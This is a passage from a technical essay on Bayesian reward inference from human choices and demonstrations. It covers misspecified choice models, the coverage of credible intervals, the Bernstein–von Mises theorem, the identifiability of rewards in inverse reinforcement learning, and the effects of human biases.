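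The same idea can limit what a robot wrongly learns when people correct it by pushing it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier version of this work, gives the example of a woman who pushes the arm away from herself when the robot's model includes only distance from the table. The method compares her push with the smallest push that would have changed the table distance by the same amount. A mostly sideways push is an inefficient way to move the arm towards a table, so the robot learns little from it. Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 more participants. When the corrections concerned a missing feature, the robot's final behaviour was significantly closer to the target than that of a robot with a fixed β. When the model included the feature, there was no significant difference. The method only helps the robot avoid learning a false preference, and the robot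 still doesn't learn the missing one.

Some kinds of misspecification are easier to notice than a missing feature. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies robots that are wrong about which options a person considered but whose prior contains the true reward. If the person picks an option outside the robot's assumed choice set, the mistake is immediately obvious. A missing feature produces no such contradiction, because the Boltzmann-rational model gives every available action some probability.

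*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a newer method, in which the robot gives each feature its own β and asks the person for clarification. When a feature's β is near zero, the robot can't tell from the demonstrations whether the person is indifferent to the feature or wasn't attending to it. Features that people control deliberately vary little from one demonstration to the next, so the robot picks out those that vary a lot, tells the person in words that it is unsure about them, and requests new demonstrations. In simulation and in a user study, this recovered people's rewards significantly better than random questions or passive data collection. However, the robot starts with a list of candidate features and can't ask about any others.

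### Which coverage should a Bayesian want?

Statisticians disagree about whether low coverage at θ = 3 is a fault. On one view, a Bayesian who believes the prior needs only prior-averaged coverage. People with θ = 3 are rare under that prior, so it is worth missing some of them to get narrower intervals for everyone else.

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves a theorem that seems to support this. It shows that a coherent forecaster (one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability) who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. For example, he must assign probability one to his 75% credible intervals containing the truth 75% of the time. Given what he knows at each step, he expects the gap between outcome and forecast to be zero, so he expects the gaps to average out. *The calibration question* (1984) goes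 further, arguing that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any event, and that every coherent set of opinions is well calibrated in a sense the paper defines.

Dawid found the theorem troubling. Real forecasters are rarely well calibrated, yet a coherent one has to give his own miscalibration zero probability. If 80% of daily temperatures turned out higher than the medians he forecast, he would have to attribute this to chance and keep forecasting as before. Dawid concluded that a forecaster should revise or discard his probabilities when they clearly conflict with reality, as he would the output of a medical diagnosis program, although this is incoherent. In a comment printed with the paper, Joseph Kadane replied that coherence only requires beliefs to be consistent with one another. Someone who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on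 no even-numbered day is still coherent. Dawid had also wondered whether a coherent distribution could avoid the conflict by taking account of its own past calibration, and Oakes (1985) proved that no such distribution exists.

The theorem is weak support for a reward posterior in any case. According to Kadane and Lichtenstein's *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982), a coherent Bayesian who knows the outcomes of all earlier events always expects to be calibrated, but one without that feedback expects this only under further conditions. A weather forecaster gets the feedback the next day, but a system that infers rewards observes only what people choose and never their θ.

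The opposing standard requires coverage at every possible truth. Rubin (2019), in *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician*, explains it using a table with one column for each possible truth. The analyst simulates many datasets in each column and counts how many of the intervals contain that column's true value. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals, required a 90% interval to reach at least 90% coverage in every column. A Bayesian instead averages coverage across the columns, weighted by the prior. The interval in the one-parameter example meets the Bayesian standard but falls far short of Neyman's.

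In *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, Rubin (1984) argued that applied Bayesians need frequency calculations as well as a carefully chosen model. Rubin's 2019 paper recommends using Bayesian models to build procedures, then testing how often those procedures are right in realistic situations broader than the models assume. For a reward posterior, that means simulating people whose values do not follow the prior.

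A middle position is to average a procedure's performance over the problems it is used on in practice. Berger (2023), in *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism*, imagines a program whose reported confidence averages 90% over many uses while only 70% of its intervals contain the truth. Berger argues that even Bayesians should see that something is very wrong, and suggests overly concentrated priors as a possible cause. The population N(0, 2²) is an example of this problem, with the same figures.

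On this view, low coverage at particular true values can be harmless. In *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis*, Bayarri and Berger (2003) discuss a 95% interval for a success rate estimated from 50 trials. Its coverage drops to 88.4% when the true rate is 0.049, but the dip is so narrow that averaging over nearby rates brings coverage back to about 95%. They see no practical problem, because statisticians use intervals on a series of different problems, where the true value varies.

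That defence doesn't help the person with θ = 3. Her coverage is low because she is far from the prior's mean, and people like her have the same problem. Average coverage is 27% for a group whose values follow N(3, 0.5²). Her values also persist from one task to the next, so her coverage stays low. A company can judge its system by average coverage over its real users, but it also needs the fixed-truth figures to see which users the intervals miss most often. The usual test instead reports coverage averaged over the prior.

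### Estimating the prior from many people

Ratings from many people give much better evidence about whether the prior is right than one rating does. If values follow the prior N(0, 1), ratings across people should have variance 2, with 1 from differences in values and 1 from errors. If values instead follow N(0, 2²), the variance is 5. An engineer who knows the error variance can subtract it and estimate that values have variance 4. A hierarchical model makes this kind of estimate by treating each person's θ as a draw from a population and using everyone's data to estimate the population's mean and spread.

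With the corrected prior N(0, 2²), the interval becomes 0.8y ± 1.471, and its coverage averages 90% over this population. Coverage rises from 25% to 86% at θ = 3 and from 5% to 80% at θ = 4. Estimating the variance for this correction takes a reasonable number of people. The standard error of the estimate is about 0.7 with 100 people and 2.4 with ten.

Estimating how much people's values differ also requires a correct choice model. If each person gives only one rating, a total variance of 5 fits people whose values differ a lot and who rate carefully (4 from values, 1 from rating error) just as well as people whose values differ little and who rate carelessly (1 from values, 4 from rating error). Repeated ratings from the same people can separate the two sources of variance if the errors are independent.

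A better prior doesn't make coverage equal for everyone. In the population N(2, 1), a hierarchical model would learn the right mean and raise average coverage from 59% to 90%. But coverage for someone with θ = 0, two units from the new mean, would fall from 98% to 63%. *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage* (Yu and Hoff, 2016) describes this as a general property of such intervals, with coverage too high for groups near the overall average and too low for those far from it. Cai and colleagues note that, partly for this reason, practitioners often want to pull estimates towards the average less than Bayesian inference recommends.

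The assumed shape of the population can also be wrong. Suppose 90% of people are indifferent between A and B (θ = 0), 5% have θ = 3.16 and 5% have θ = −3.16. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1, so a hierarchical model that assumes a bell curve would fit N(0, 1). Coverage is 98% for the indifferent majority and 20% for everyone else, which averages 90%. If someone gives a rating of 3, the interval runs from 0.34 to 2.66, but nobody in the population has a θ in that range.

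Average coverage happens to be right here, but Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020) warn in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* that it can fall well short when the bell curve is wrong. The risk is greater when people differ little compared with the errors in their ratings. For instance, if 76% of people have θ = 0 and the rest are split between 0.65 and −0.65, average coverage is only 80%. Armstrong and colleagues keep the usual estimate but widen the interval enough to guarantee average coverage whatever the population's shape. The guarantee covers only the average, so it doesn't protect a minority like the one in the earlier example. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2026) instead estimates the population's distribution without assuming a shape. With enough people, that approach could reveal the earlier example's three groups and show that someone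 who gives a rating of 3 has an 83% chance of having θ = 3.16.

An interval can also have 90% coverage at every θ. The simplest way is to ignore the prior and use y ± 1.645, which is 41% wider than the credible interval. Yu and Hoff instead build on a method that John Pratt published in 1963. For each candidate θ, the analyst chooses a range that would contain the rating 90% of the time if that θ were true. The interval consists of every θ whose range includes the actual rating. Any such choice of ranges gives 90% coverage at every θ, so Pratt used the prior to choose the ones that make the intervals narrowest on average.

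In the one-parameter example, a rating of 0 gives a Pratt interval of ±1.28, not much wider than the credible interval of ±1.163. After a rating of 5, which is very unlikely under the prior, the Pratt interval runs from 1.24 to 6.28, more than twice the width of the credible interval. A wrong prior therefore widens the interval instead of reducing its coverage. Yu and Hoff's version estimates the prior from all the groups and keeps the coverage constant for each group.

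An estimated prior describes the people who supplied the data, who may differ from the people who later use the system. The participants in the correction study by Bobu and colleagues were aged 18 to 30 and came from a campus community, and ten of the 12 had a technical background. A prior estimated from a group like that could be off-centre or too narrow for older people at home. Data from more people also cannot supply a missing feature. If the reward model has no term for distance from the person, a hierarchical model will estimate how the laptop weight varies across the population, and everyone whose corrections were really meant to keep hot coffee away from themselves will push that estimate further from the truth.

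## Does more data make the intervals right?

More data from the same person corrects a wrong prior if the choice model is right and the person's behaviour can reveal the reward. If the choice model is wrong, more data doesn't correct it, but the intervals still narrow, sometimes around the wrong value, so coverage can fall as data is added.

In the one-parameter example, suppose a person gives n ratings with independent errors and average ȳ. The posterior is N(nȳ/(n + 1), 1/(n + 1)), so the prior has the same effect as one extra rating of 0. For someone with θ = 3, the prior pulls the estimate down by 1.5 on average after one rating, but by only 0.12 after 25. The interval's coverage of her θ rises from 25% to 85%.

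For the wider population N(0, 2²), average coverage after n ratings is

coverage = 2Φ(1.645 √((n + 1)/(n + 4))) − 1

This is 70% after one rating and 88% after 25, and it approaches 90% as n grows.

### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that the same thing happens in a wide class of models. Given enough data, the posterior is close to a bell curve around the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the value that makes the data most probable. The prior no longer matters. In symbols,

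sup_B | P(θ ∈ B | y₁, …, yₙ) − N(θ̂ₙ, 1/(n I(θ₀)))(B) | → 0

Here θ₀ is the true value and θ̂ₙ is the maximum-likelihood estimate. I(θ₀) is the Fisher information, which measures how much one observation tells us about θ. The expression inside the bars is the difference between the probabilities that the posterior and the bell curve give to a set of values B. By the theorem, the largest such difference shrinks to zero in probability as n grows.

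Over repeated datasets, the estimate θ̂ₙ varies around θ₀ with variance close to 1/(n I(θ₀)). The posterior has the same variance, so a 90% credible interval contains θ₀ about 90% of the time. This coverage holds at a fixed θ₀, for the person with θ = 3 as well as for the average person, so with enough data credible intervals are also confidence intervals in Neyman's sense.

The standard version of the theorem has five conditions:

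- The observations are independent draws from the model, for some true value θ₀.
- The number of parameters is finite and stays the same as data accumulate, and θ₀ isn't at the edge of its allowed range.
- The log-likelihood is smooth near θ₀, and the Fisher information is positive. Statisticians call such models regular.
- Enough data can distinguish θ₀ from every value outside a small neighbourhood of it, so the model is identified.
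- The prior density is continuous and positive around θ₀.

According to Kleijn and van der Vaart's *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (2012), Pierre-Simon Laplace published an early result of this kind in 1820. Sergei Bernstein proved a later version in 1917, and Richard von Mises proved another in 1931.

The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. In the rating model, each rating has a Fisher information of 1. In the Boltzmann-rational model, a choice between A and B has a Fisher information of β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing A. At β = 1, it takes about five choices to match one rating if θ = 1, and about 22 if θ = 3, because someone with a strong preference nearly always chooses the same option. At θ = 3, the system therefore needs roughly 550 choices to learn as much as it would from 25 ratings. The prior's influence fades most slowly for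 people with strong preferences, whom it also describes worst.

### Intervals of the wrong width

Suppose the person's errors have a standard deviation of 2, but the choice model assumes 1. The average of n ratings then varies around θ with standard deviation 2/√n, while the posterior's standard deviation is about 1/√n. The intervals have the right centre but are only half as wide as they should be, and coverage tends to 59%. If the real errors had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead, coverage would tend to 99.9%.

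Kleijn and van der Vaart proved a version of the theorem for wrong models like this one. The posterior still approaches a bell curve centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, but its variance no longer has to match the variance of that estimate over repeated datasets:

posterior variance ≈ V⁻¹/n

variance of the estimate ≈ V⁻¹ J V⁻¹/n

V is the average curvature of the log-likelihood at the best-fitting value, and J is the variance of its slope there across observations. The matrix V⁻¹ J V⁻¹ is called the sandwich covariance. If the model is correct, J equals V, and the estimate's variance matches what the posterior implies. In the example, V is 1 and J is 4, so the estimate's variance is four times what the posterior implies. Kleijn and van der Vaart use the same bell-curve model to show that coverage can come arbitrarily close to 0% or 100%, depending on the real size of the errors.

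A better estimator wouldn't make the narrow intervals right. *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) explains that when nobody knows the true model, no unbiased estimator of the best-fitting value can have a lower variance than the sandwich covariance.

Errors of the right size can cause the same problem if they aren't independent. Suppose a person gives 100 ratings in ten sessions of ten, and half the variance of each error comes from a mood that lasts for the whole session. Each error still has variance 1, as the model assumes. But the moods average out over only ten sessions, so the average of the 100 ratings has a variance of 0.055 instead of 0.01, and coverage is about 52%.

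A model's intervals can have the wrong width even when their centre is right. Koers, Szabó and van der Vaart (2023), in *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models*, study the practice of replacing a complicated likelihood with a normal distribution that has the correct mean and covariance. They prove that, under suitable conditions, the posterior converges to the true parameter, but its credible sets can be too narrow or too wide. Their motivating example comes from astronomy, where different methods of measuring the universe's expansion rate give error bars that don't overlap. The cause could be differences between the models or statistical error.

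An engineer with repeated ratings from the same person can often detect that the assumed error width is wrong. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the ratings scatter around their average with variance 4 instead of the assumed 1. A mood shared by all the ratings in a session is less obvious, but it makes the session averages differ more than independent errors would.

### Intervals around the wrong value

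A systematic bias is harder to detect and does more damage. Suppose people rate the first option on the screen slightly higher, and A always appears first. Each rating is then θ + 0.5 plus an error from N(0, 1), but the choice model leaves out the 0.5. The table compares this mistake with the previous two. In the second and third rows, the true values come from the prior, so the prior is correct.

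| What is wrong | Coverage after 1 rating | After 10 | After 25 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values vary twice as much as the prior assumes | 70% | 86% | 88% | 89% |
| Rating errors are twice as large as the model assumes | 70% | 61% | 60% | 59% |
| Ratings are 0.5 too high on average | 88% | 55% | 21% | 0.04% |

After one rating, the bias is the least harmful of the three. The interval extends 1.163 either side of its centre, which is more than twice an error of 0.5. After 100 ratings, it extends only 0.164 either side of a centre that is about 0.5 too high, so only about one interval in 2,300 contains the truth.

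The posterior is settling on θ + 0.5, the pseudo-true value. In general, this is the value under which the model gives the real behaviour the highest average log probability. It also minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of behaviour is from the real one. When the parameter is a reward function, this value is called the pseudo-true reward. Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem describes a posterior that concentrates around this point, wherever the true value lies. Faster approximate methods have the same problem, as Wang and Blei prove in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* that variational posteriors centre on the same point.

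In the biased example, the model fits the ratings perfectly. Someone with no bias whose value is θ + 0.5 would produce ratings with the same distribution, so more ratings of this kind can't expose the mistake, and the experimenter has to change how she collects them. If she alternated which option came first, half the ratings would be 0.5 too high and half 0.5 too low, and the average would be right.

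The sandwich covariance doesn't help here, because it corrects the width of intervals for the pseudo-true value. Bochkina notes that statisticians usually assume this value is the parameter of interest, although the two can differ. Even at twice their width, the intervals in the example would contain θ only about 5% of the time after 100 ratings.

How far coverage falls depends on the size of the bias relative to the posterior's standard deviation. When the two are equal, coverage is 74%. A bias of 0.5 equals the standard deviation after about five ratings, and a bias of 0.1 does so after about 100. With enough ratings, any fixed bias, however small, makes the intervals useless.

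A wrong rationality coefficient produces a wrong centre too. In the rating model, the assumed size of the errors affects the width of the intervals and how much the prior influences the estimate, but not where the posterior settles. In the Boltzmann-rational model, β also sets the scale of the inferred reward. Suppose a person with θ = 1 chooses with β = 1, so she picks A 73% of the time. If an engineer assumes β = 2, that frequency implies θ = 0.5, and the posterior settles there. After 100 choices, a typical 90% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.7. Every value is halved, so the ratios between the values of different options are still correct. But any decision that depends on the size of a reward, such as whether an improvement is worth a known cost, will use a value half as large as it should be.

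Wrong assumptions about planning have similar effects. Suppose a person is equally likely to choose a snack worth 1 to her now or a meal worth 2 to her one step later, because she discounts later rewards by half. If a model is given the snack's value but assumes she discounts by only 10%, its estimate of the meal's value converges to 1/0.9, or about 1.11. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, a 2024 paper, proves that when the discount factors are wrong, the set of rewards that reproduce the observed behaviour may not contain the true reward. Its experiments also suggest that data can partly check the assumed discount factors, because with enough people who share a reward but discount differently, only a small set of discount factors is compatible with any reward at all.

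### Rewards that the data cannot pin down

Even with a correct choice model, the behaviour may not contain enough information to determine the reward. In the two-route example, route A passes one unit farther than route B from both the laptop and the person. Suppose the robot's model now has weight θ₁ on distance from the laptop and weight θ₂ on distance from the person, each with the prior N(0, 1). A rating of A over B is θ₁ + θ₂ plus an error, so repeated ratings can determine the sum of the weights but give no information about their difference.

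Suppose the robot has so many ratings that it knows the sum is 2. It can write the laptop weight as half the sum plus half the difference:

θ₁ = (θ₁ + θ₂)/2 + (θ₁ − θ₂)/2

θ₁ is half the sum plus half the difference. Half the sum is 1. Half the difference has variance 1/2 under the prior and is independent of the sum, so the ratings don't change its distribution. The posterior for θ₁ is therefore N(1, 1/2), and its 90% interval runs from −0.163 to 2.163. A single rating of 2 in the one-parameter example gave the same result, because the rating error there added the same uncertainty as the unknown θ₂ does here. More ratings would have averaged out that error, but they can't average out θ₂.

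A person with θ₁ = 3 and θ₂ = −1 wants her coffee far from the laptop but within her own reach. Her θ₁ + θ₂ is 2, so with enough ratings the robot gives her this interval, which excludes her θ₁ of 3. Her coverage is about 0.15% after one rating and tends to zero as ratings accumulate.

With unlimited ratings, the interval contains θ₁ if the two weights differ by less than 2.326 and misses it if they differ by more. Under the prior, the weights differ by less than 2.326 for 90% of people. Coverage averaged over the prior is therefore exactly 90%, but the interval always contains θ₁ for those people and never does for the other 10%.

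More data also doesn't fully correct the error from a wrong prior here, because the prior's influence fades only in the directions that the data can inform. If both weights follow N(0, 2²) in the real population, coverage tends to 59% as the data grow, whereas it would recover to 90% if the data identified θ₁.

The identified set contains every parameter value that would remain possible even with unlimited data. Moon and Schorfheide (2012) show in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* that, in large samples, Bayesian highest-posterior-density sets exclude parts of the estimated identified set, while frequentist confidence sets extend beyond its edges. Suppose two weights must each lie between −3 and 3, and the data determine only their sum, which is 2. Then θ₁ can be anywhere from −1 to 3. A frequentist interval has to cover that whole range, since any value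 in it could be the truth. The credible interval covers only the middle of the range because the prior makes large, opposite weights unlikely. Even if the prior made every value from −1 to 3 equally probable, a 90% credible interval would leave out a tenth of the range.

Inferring rewards from demonstrations has this problem on a larger scale. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that an observer knows exactly how often a person takes each action in each state. Their choice model is a close relative of the Boltzmann-rational one, in which the person's planning takes account of her own future randomness. They prove that the rewards compatible with this behaviour are exactly those of the form

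f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here π(a | s) is the observed probability of action a in state s, λ sets how random the person's choices are (it corresponds to 1/β), γ is the discount factor, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, there is a reward that produces the same behaviour. In a world with 64 states and five actions in each, there are 320 rewards to learn. The five action probabilities in a state must add up to one, so the behaviour determines only 4 × 64 = 256 independent numbers. That leaves 64 undetermined, one for each state's value of v.

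Some of this freedom comes from potential shaping. Suppose we add γ to a person's reward for every step into the kitchen, subtract 1 for every step out, and subtract 1 − γ for every step she spends inside. With discounting, these changes add up to the same total for every route from a given starting point, so they give her no reason to behave differently. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour leaves a reward ambiguous in this way and in one other.

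The second ambiguity arises when an action can have several outcomes. Suppose a person walks along an icy path where she slips 10% of the time. A reward of 2 for arriving safely and −8 for slipping averages 1, and so does a reward of 1 for either outcome. Her choices can't show which reward is right, even though she minds slipping only under the first.

A robot that only has to act well in the same environment can often ignore these ambiguities, because rewards that explain the behaviour equally well also make the same actions best. The ambiguities matter when the environment changes. If the chance of slipping on the path rises to 50%, the first reward gives an average of −3 and the second still gives 1. The gap can be even larger if rewards can depend on an action's outcome. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any average values one chooses for the actions whose outcome probabilities have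 changed, some reward produces those values and still fits the original behaviour perfectly.

The remedy is to observe the same reward under different conditions. In the route example, ratings of a third route that differs from B only in its distance from the laptop would reveal θ₁ directly. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper, gives the exact condition under which this is possible for two people who share a reward but act in different environments. Behaviour alone can't determine the constant in these settings. The constant is harmless when the task never ends, but it can decide whether a robot that may stop will continue.

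Comparisons between pieces of behaviour can be more informative than demonstrations. If people compare sequences of steps of any length and make errors exactly as the Boltzmann-rational model describes, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every step that is possible in the environment. According to Skalse and colleagues, this is possible because how often people pick the worse sequence indicates how much worse it is. A rater who never erred would reveal only the order of the sequences. Using comparisons reduces the ambiguity but relies more heavily on the choice model. If people's errors follow some other rule, the same calculation gives the wrong sizes for the differences in reward.

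Another approach is to report every reward compatible with the data, as Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do for several imperfect demonstrators in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. An engineer sets an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour, and the method keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators are within their limits. Adding demonstrators can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues also construct datasets on which the set comes as close as desired to the rewards that make the ideal behaviour optimal, while two standard estimators, one of them related to the Boltzmann-rational model, keep an error that doesn't shrink. One reason is that fitting by likelihood tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, even when it isn't what serves them best. However, the set can include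 a constant reward, under which all behaviour is equally good, and it can exclude the true reward if a limit is too strict.

### Very flexible reward models

The theorem also requires the number of parameters to stay fixed as data accumulate. An engineer who doesn't know which features matter may prefer a model that can represent almost any reward, with infinitely many parameters or a number that grows with the data.

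In *On the Bernstein–von Mises theorem with infinite-dimensional parameters*, David Freedman (1999) analysed a model with infinitely many unknown values, θ₁, θ₂, θ₃, …. The analyst observes each one with an independent error of variance 1/n. In the main example, the prior for θᵢ is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1/i², so the later values are probably small. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem holds for any fixed number of these values, but it fails for the distance between the whole estimated sequence and the true one.

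This happens because the data never overwhelm the prior for all the values at once. However large n is, the errors are still much larger than the values far enough along the sequence, and the prior pulls the estimates of those values towards zero. A Bayesian analysis treats the resulting error as random because it treats the true values as random, but if the true values are fixed, part of that error is a bias that has the same effect in every dataset. By Freedman's formulas, this bias accounts for an eighth of the posterior variance of the squared distance in the main example.

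If a region contains every sequence within a certain distance of the estimate and holds 90% of the posterior probability, its coverage averages 90% over the prior. At a given large sample size, coverage is about 84% for a truth whose bias is one standard deviation worse than average and 96% for one whose bias is one standard deviation better. Coverage for a fixed truth doesn't converge as the sample grows. Freedman proved that for almost every truth drawn from the prior, the bias is arbitrarily many standard deviations worse than average at some sample sizes and better at others, so coverage comes close to 0% at the former and 100% at the latter.

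Intervals can be less reliable when the truth is untypical under the prior. A 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob guarantees that, under mild conditions, the posterior settles on the truth as data accumulate, except for a set of truths with zero prior probability. Kleijn (2017) explains in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* that this exceptional set is usually negligible in models with a few parameters but can be very large in flexible ones. *Accuracy of Gaussian approximation in nonparametric Bernstein–von Mises Theorem* (2019) gives the rule of thumb that credible sets become unreliable when the estimate's squared bias exceeds its variance.

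Researchers later found priors and regions that do have the right coverage. In *Nonparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorems in Gaussian white noise*, Castillo and Nickl (2012) used a measure of distance that gives less weight to fine detail. For a broad class of priors, they obtained credible sets whose coverage at a fixed truth tends to exactly the nominal level. They extended the approach to bands around an unknown curve in *On the Bernstein-von Mises phenomenon for nonparametric Bayes procedures* (2013). Kleijn proved that, with a suitable prior, enlarging credible sets can turn them into valid confidence sets in much more general models. All these results still require the choice model to be right, and they describe what happens as data grow without limit.

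Freedman warned that models with a large but finite number of parameters have similar problems, because the data overwhelm the prior only when they are plentiful relative to the number of parameters. In the one-parameter example, if values follow N(0, 2²), 25 ratings of a single comparison bring coverage to 88%. If the 25 ratings are spread over 25 unrelated comparisons, each comparison gets one rating and coverage stays at 70%. The gridworld test of QVIRL had even less data per parameter, with at most 25 steps from which to learn 64 rewards.

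### Which failures to expect

Which failures matter most depends on how much data the system has and where the data come from. A household robot that learns from five demonstrations by its owner will have wide intervals, so a moderate bias in her behaviour reduces coverage only slightly. Its main problems are the prior and ambiguity. All five demonstrations may take place in one kitchen, where many rewards explain them equally well, and much of that ambiguity would remain after more demonstrations in the same kitchen.

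The robot's intervals will probably also be the wrong width, since demonstrations by one person on one afternoon are unlikely to be independent. This failure is the easiest to measure, because an engineer can compare the person's behaviour across days.

A company that combines ratings from thousands of people can estimate the population's average values precisely, so the prior hardly affects that estimate, and varied tasks can remove much of the ambiguity. But Skalse and colleagues point out that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational, and biases that people share don't average out. Suppose 1,000 people each give one rating, their values follow N(0, 1), and all of them rate A too highly by 0.5. The estimate of the population's mean value then has a standard error of about 0.045 but is too high by about 0.5, roughly 11 times the standard error.

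## How far do human biases throw off reward inference?

The effect of a bias depends mostly on whether the choice model includes it. A bias can make behaviour more informative if the model describes it correctly, but can produce a posterior worse than the prior if the model omits it. Standard choice models omit most known biases. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that data from real people differ detectably from data simulated with these models, and that no realistic model of behaviour will ever be free of error.

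### Simulating one choice model and fitting another

An engineer can measure the effect of a particular bias by changing one step of the coverage test. She still draws true rewards from the prior and computes the posterior with the standard choice model, but she simulates the behaviour with a biased one. Exact inference no longer guarantees that the test passes, so the result depends on the bias.

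In the one-parameter example, suppose people who prefer A give honest ratings, while people who prefer B exaggerate. If θ is negative, the average rating is 2θ instead of θ. People's values still follow the prior, N(0, 1), and the inference still assumes honest ratings.

| Ratings per person | Coverage for people who prefer A | Coverage for people who prefer B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% | 94% |
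| 10 | 90% | 43% | 67% |
| 25 | 90% | 27% | 58% |
| 100 | 90% | 13% | 52% |

After one rating, the intervals cover θ more often than they should. For people who prefer B, the prior halves the estimate and the exaggeration doubles it, so the two errors cancel. With more ratings, the prior has less influence and the posterior concentrates around 2θ. A test with one rating per person would therefore miss a problem that makes the intervals badly wrong after 25 ratings.

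The exaggeration harms the inference only because the model leaves it out. It makes ratings twice as sensitive to θ without increasing the errors, so an engineer who modelled it correctly would learn as much about θ from one exaggerated rating as from four unexaggerated ones.

### Biases in small random worlds

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, ran this kind of simulation for a wide range of biases. They used simulation because experimenters can't observe a real person's reward function or control which biases the person has. They generated 20 random worlds, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states each had an unknown reward with four possible values, which made 4³ = 64 possible reward functions. With so few, they could apply Bayes' rule exactly, so computing the posterior added no approximation error.

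A rational person in these worlds plans with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state in terms of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

Each bias alters one part of this equation. Changing the transition probabilities P produces simulated people who overestimate their control over events or expect good outcomes more often than they occur. Changing r produces prospect bias, in which losses can weigh more than gains, and large gains and losses feel smaller than they are. Lowering γ, or stopping the calculation after a few steps, produces myopia. Other simulated people followed the Boltzmann rule, discounted the near future more steeply than the distant future, or cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience.

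Chan and colleagues scored each posterior by its log loss, which is the negative natural log of the probability it gives to the true reward. Lower is better, and a uniform prior over 64 rewards scores ln 64, or 4.16.

When the model of the bias was correct, every bias except prospect bias led, at some strength, to better reward inference than perfect rationality did. After 30 steps of behaviour, moderately optimistic people were the most informative. Biases can help because people with different rewards often act alike if they are rational but can act differently if they are biased. Boltzmann-rational mistakes, for instance, reveal how much someone cares, as they do in comparisons.

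Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver cared about keeping up speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in almost the same way under all four. Inferring the reward from their driving gave a log loss of 1.383, barely below the 1.386 for a uniform prior over the four rewards. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The log loss for these drivers was 0.690, equivalent to giving the true reward a probability of 50% instead of 25%.

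The researchers then treated every biased person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. This worsened inference far more than any difference between the biases did, and it could make the log loss worse than the prior's, so that a system would have done better to ignore the behaviour. In one example, a myopic person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't plan far enough ahead to account for a larger one. A system that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational would infer from her route that the distant reward can't be worth much more than the near one.

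A log loss worse than the prior's shows that some posteriors were badly overconfident, but not how many. Log loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than coverage does. Suppose a method gives the true reward a probability of 50% in four cases out of five and one in a billion in the fifth. Its average log loss is 4.7, worse than the prior's 4.16, yet its 90% credible sets contain the true reward 80% of the time.

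An imperfect model of the bias often led to better reward inference than the Boltzmann assumption. In many cases, this held when the model had the right type of bias but the wrong strength. It also held when the model used one form of myopia, steep discounting or a short planning horizon, and the actual bias was the other.

### From model error to reward error

That last result suggests that the inferred reward improves steadily as the choice model improves. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied whether this can be guaranteed. They measured the error in the choice model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. Their method returns a single reward, the one that best fits the behaviour.

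The first of the paper's two main theorems (Theorem 2) gives a discouraging result for tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a dial. For any assumed model and any dataset, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. This holds even if each observed action must be the one this person was most likely to take.

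The proof changes the person's behaviour only in tiny regions around the observed actions. Suppose she wants a dial near 0, but a quirk makes one sliver of positions near 1 a billion times more attractive. If the sliver is a trillionth of the dial's range, she lands in it less than once in 1,000 attempts, so her behaviour is almost exactly what the model predicts. Yet each position in the sliver is more likely than any position outside it. If the dataset happens to contain only a position from the sliver, the model infers that she wants the dial near 1.

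Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to match the data exactly and the data don't represent what the person usually does. Their second main result (Theorem 3) rules out such cases by assuming that the real and assumed choice models are both strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Under this assumption,

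average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the reward changes. The average divergence covers only the states the person visits, under her true reward.

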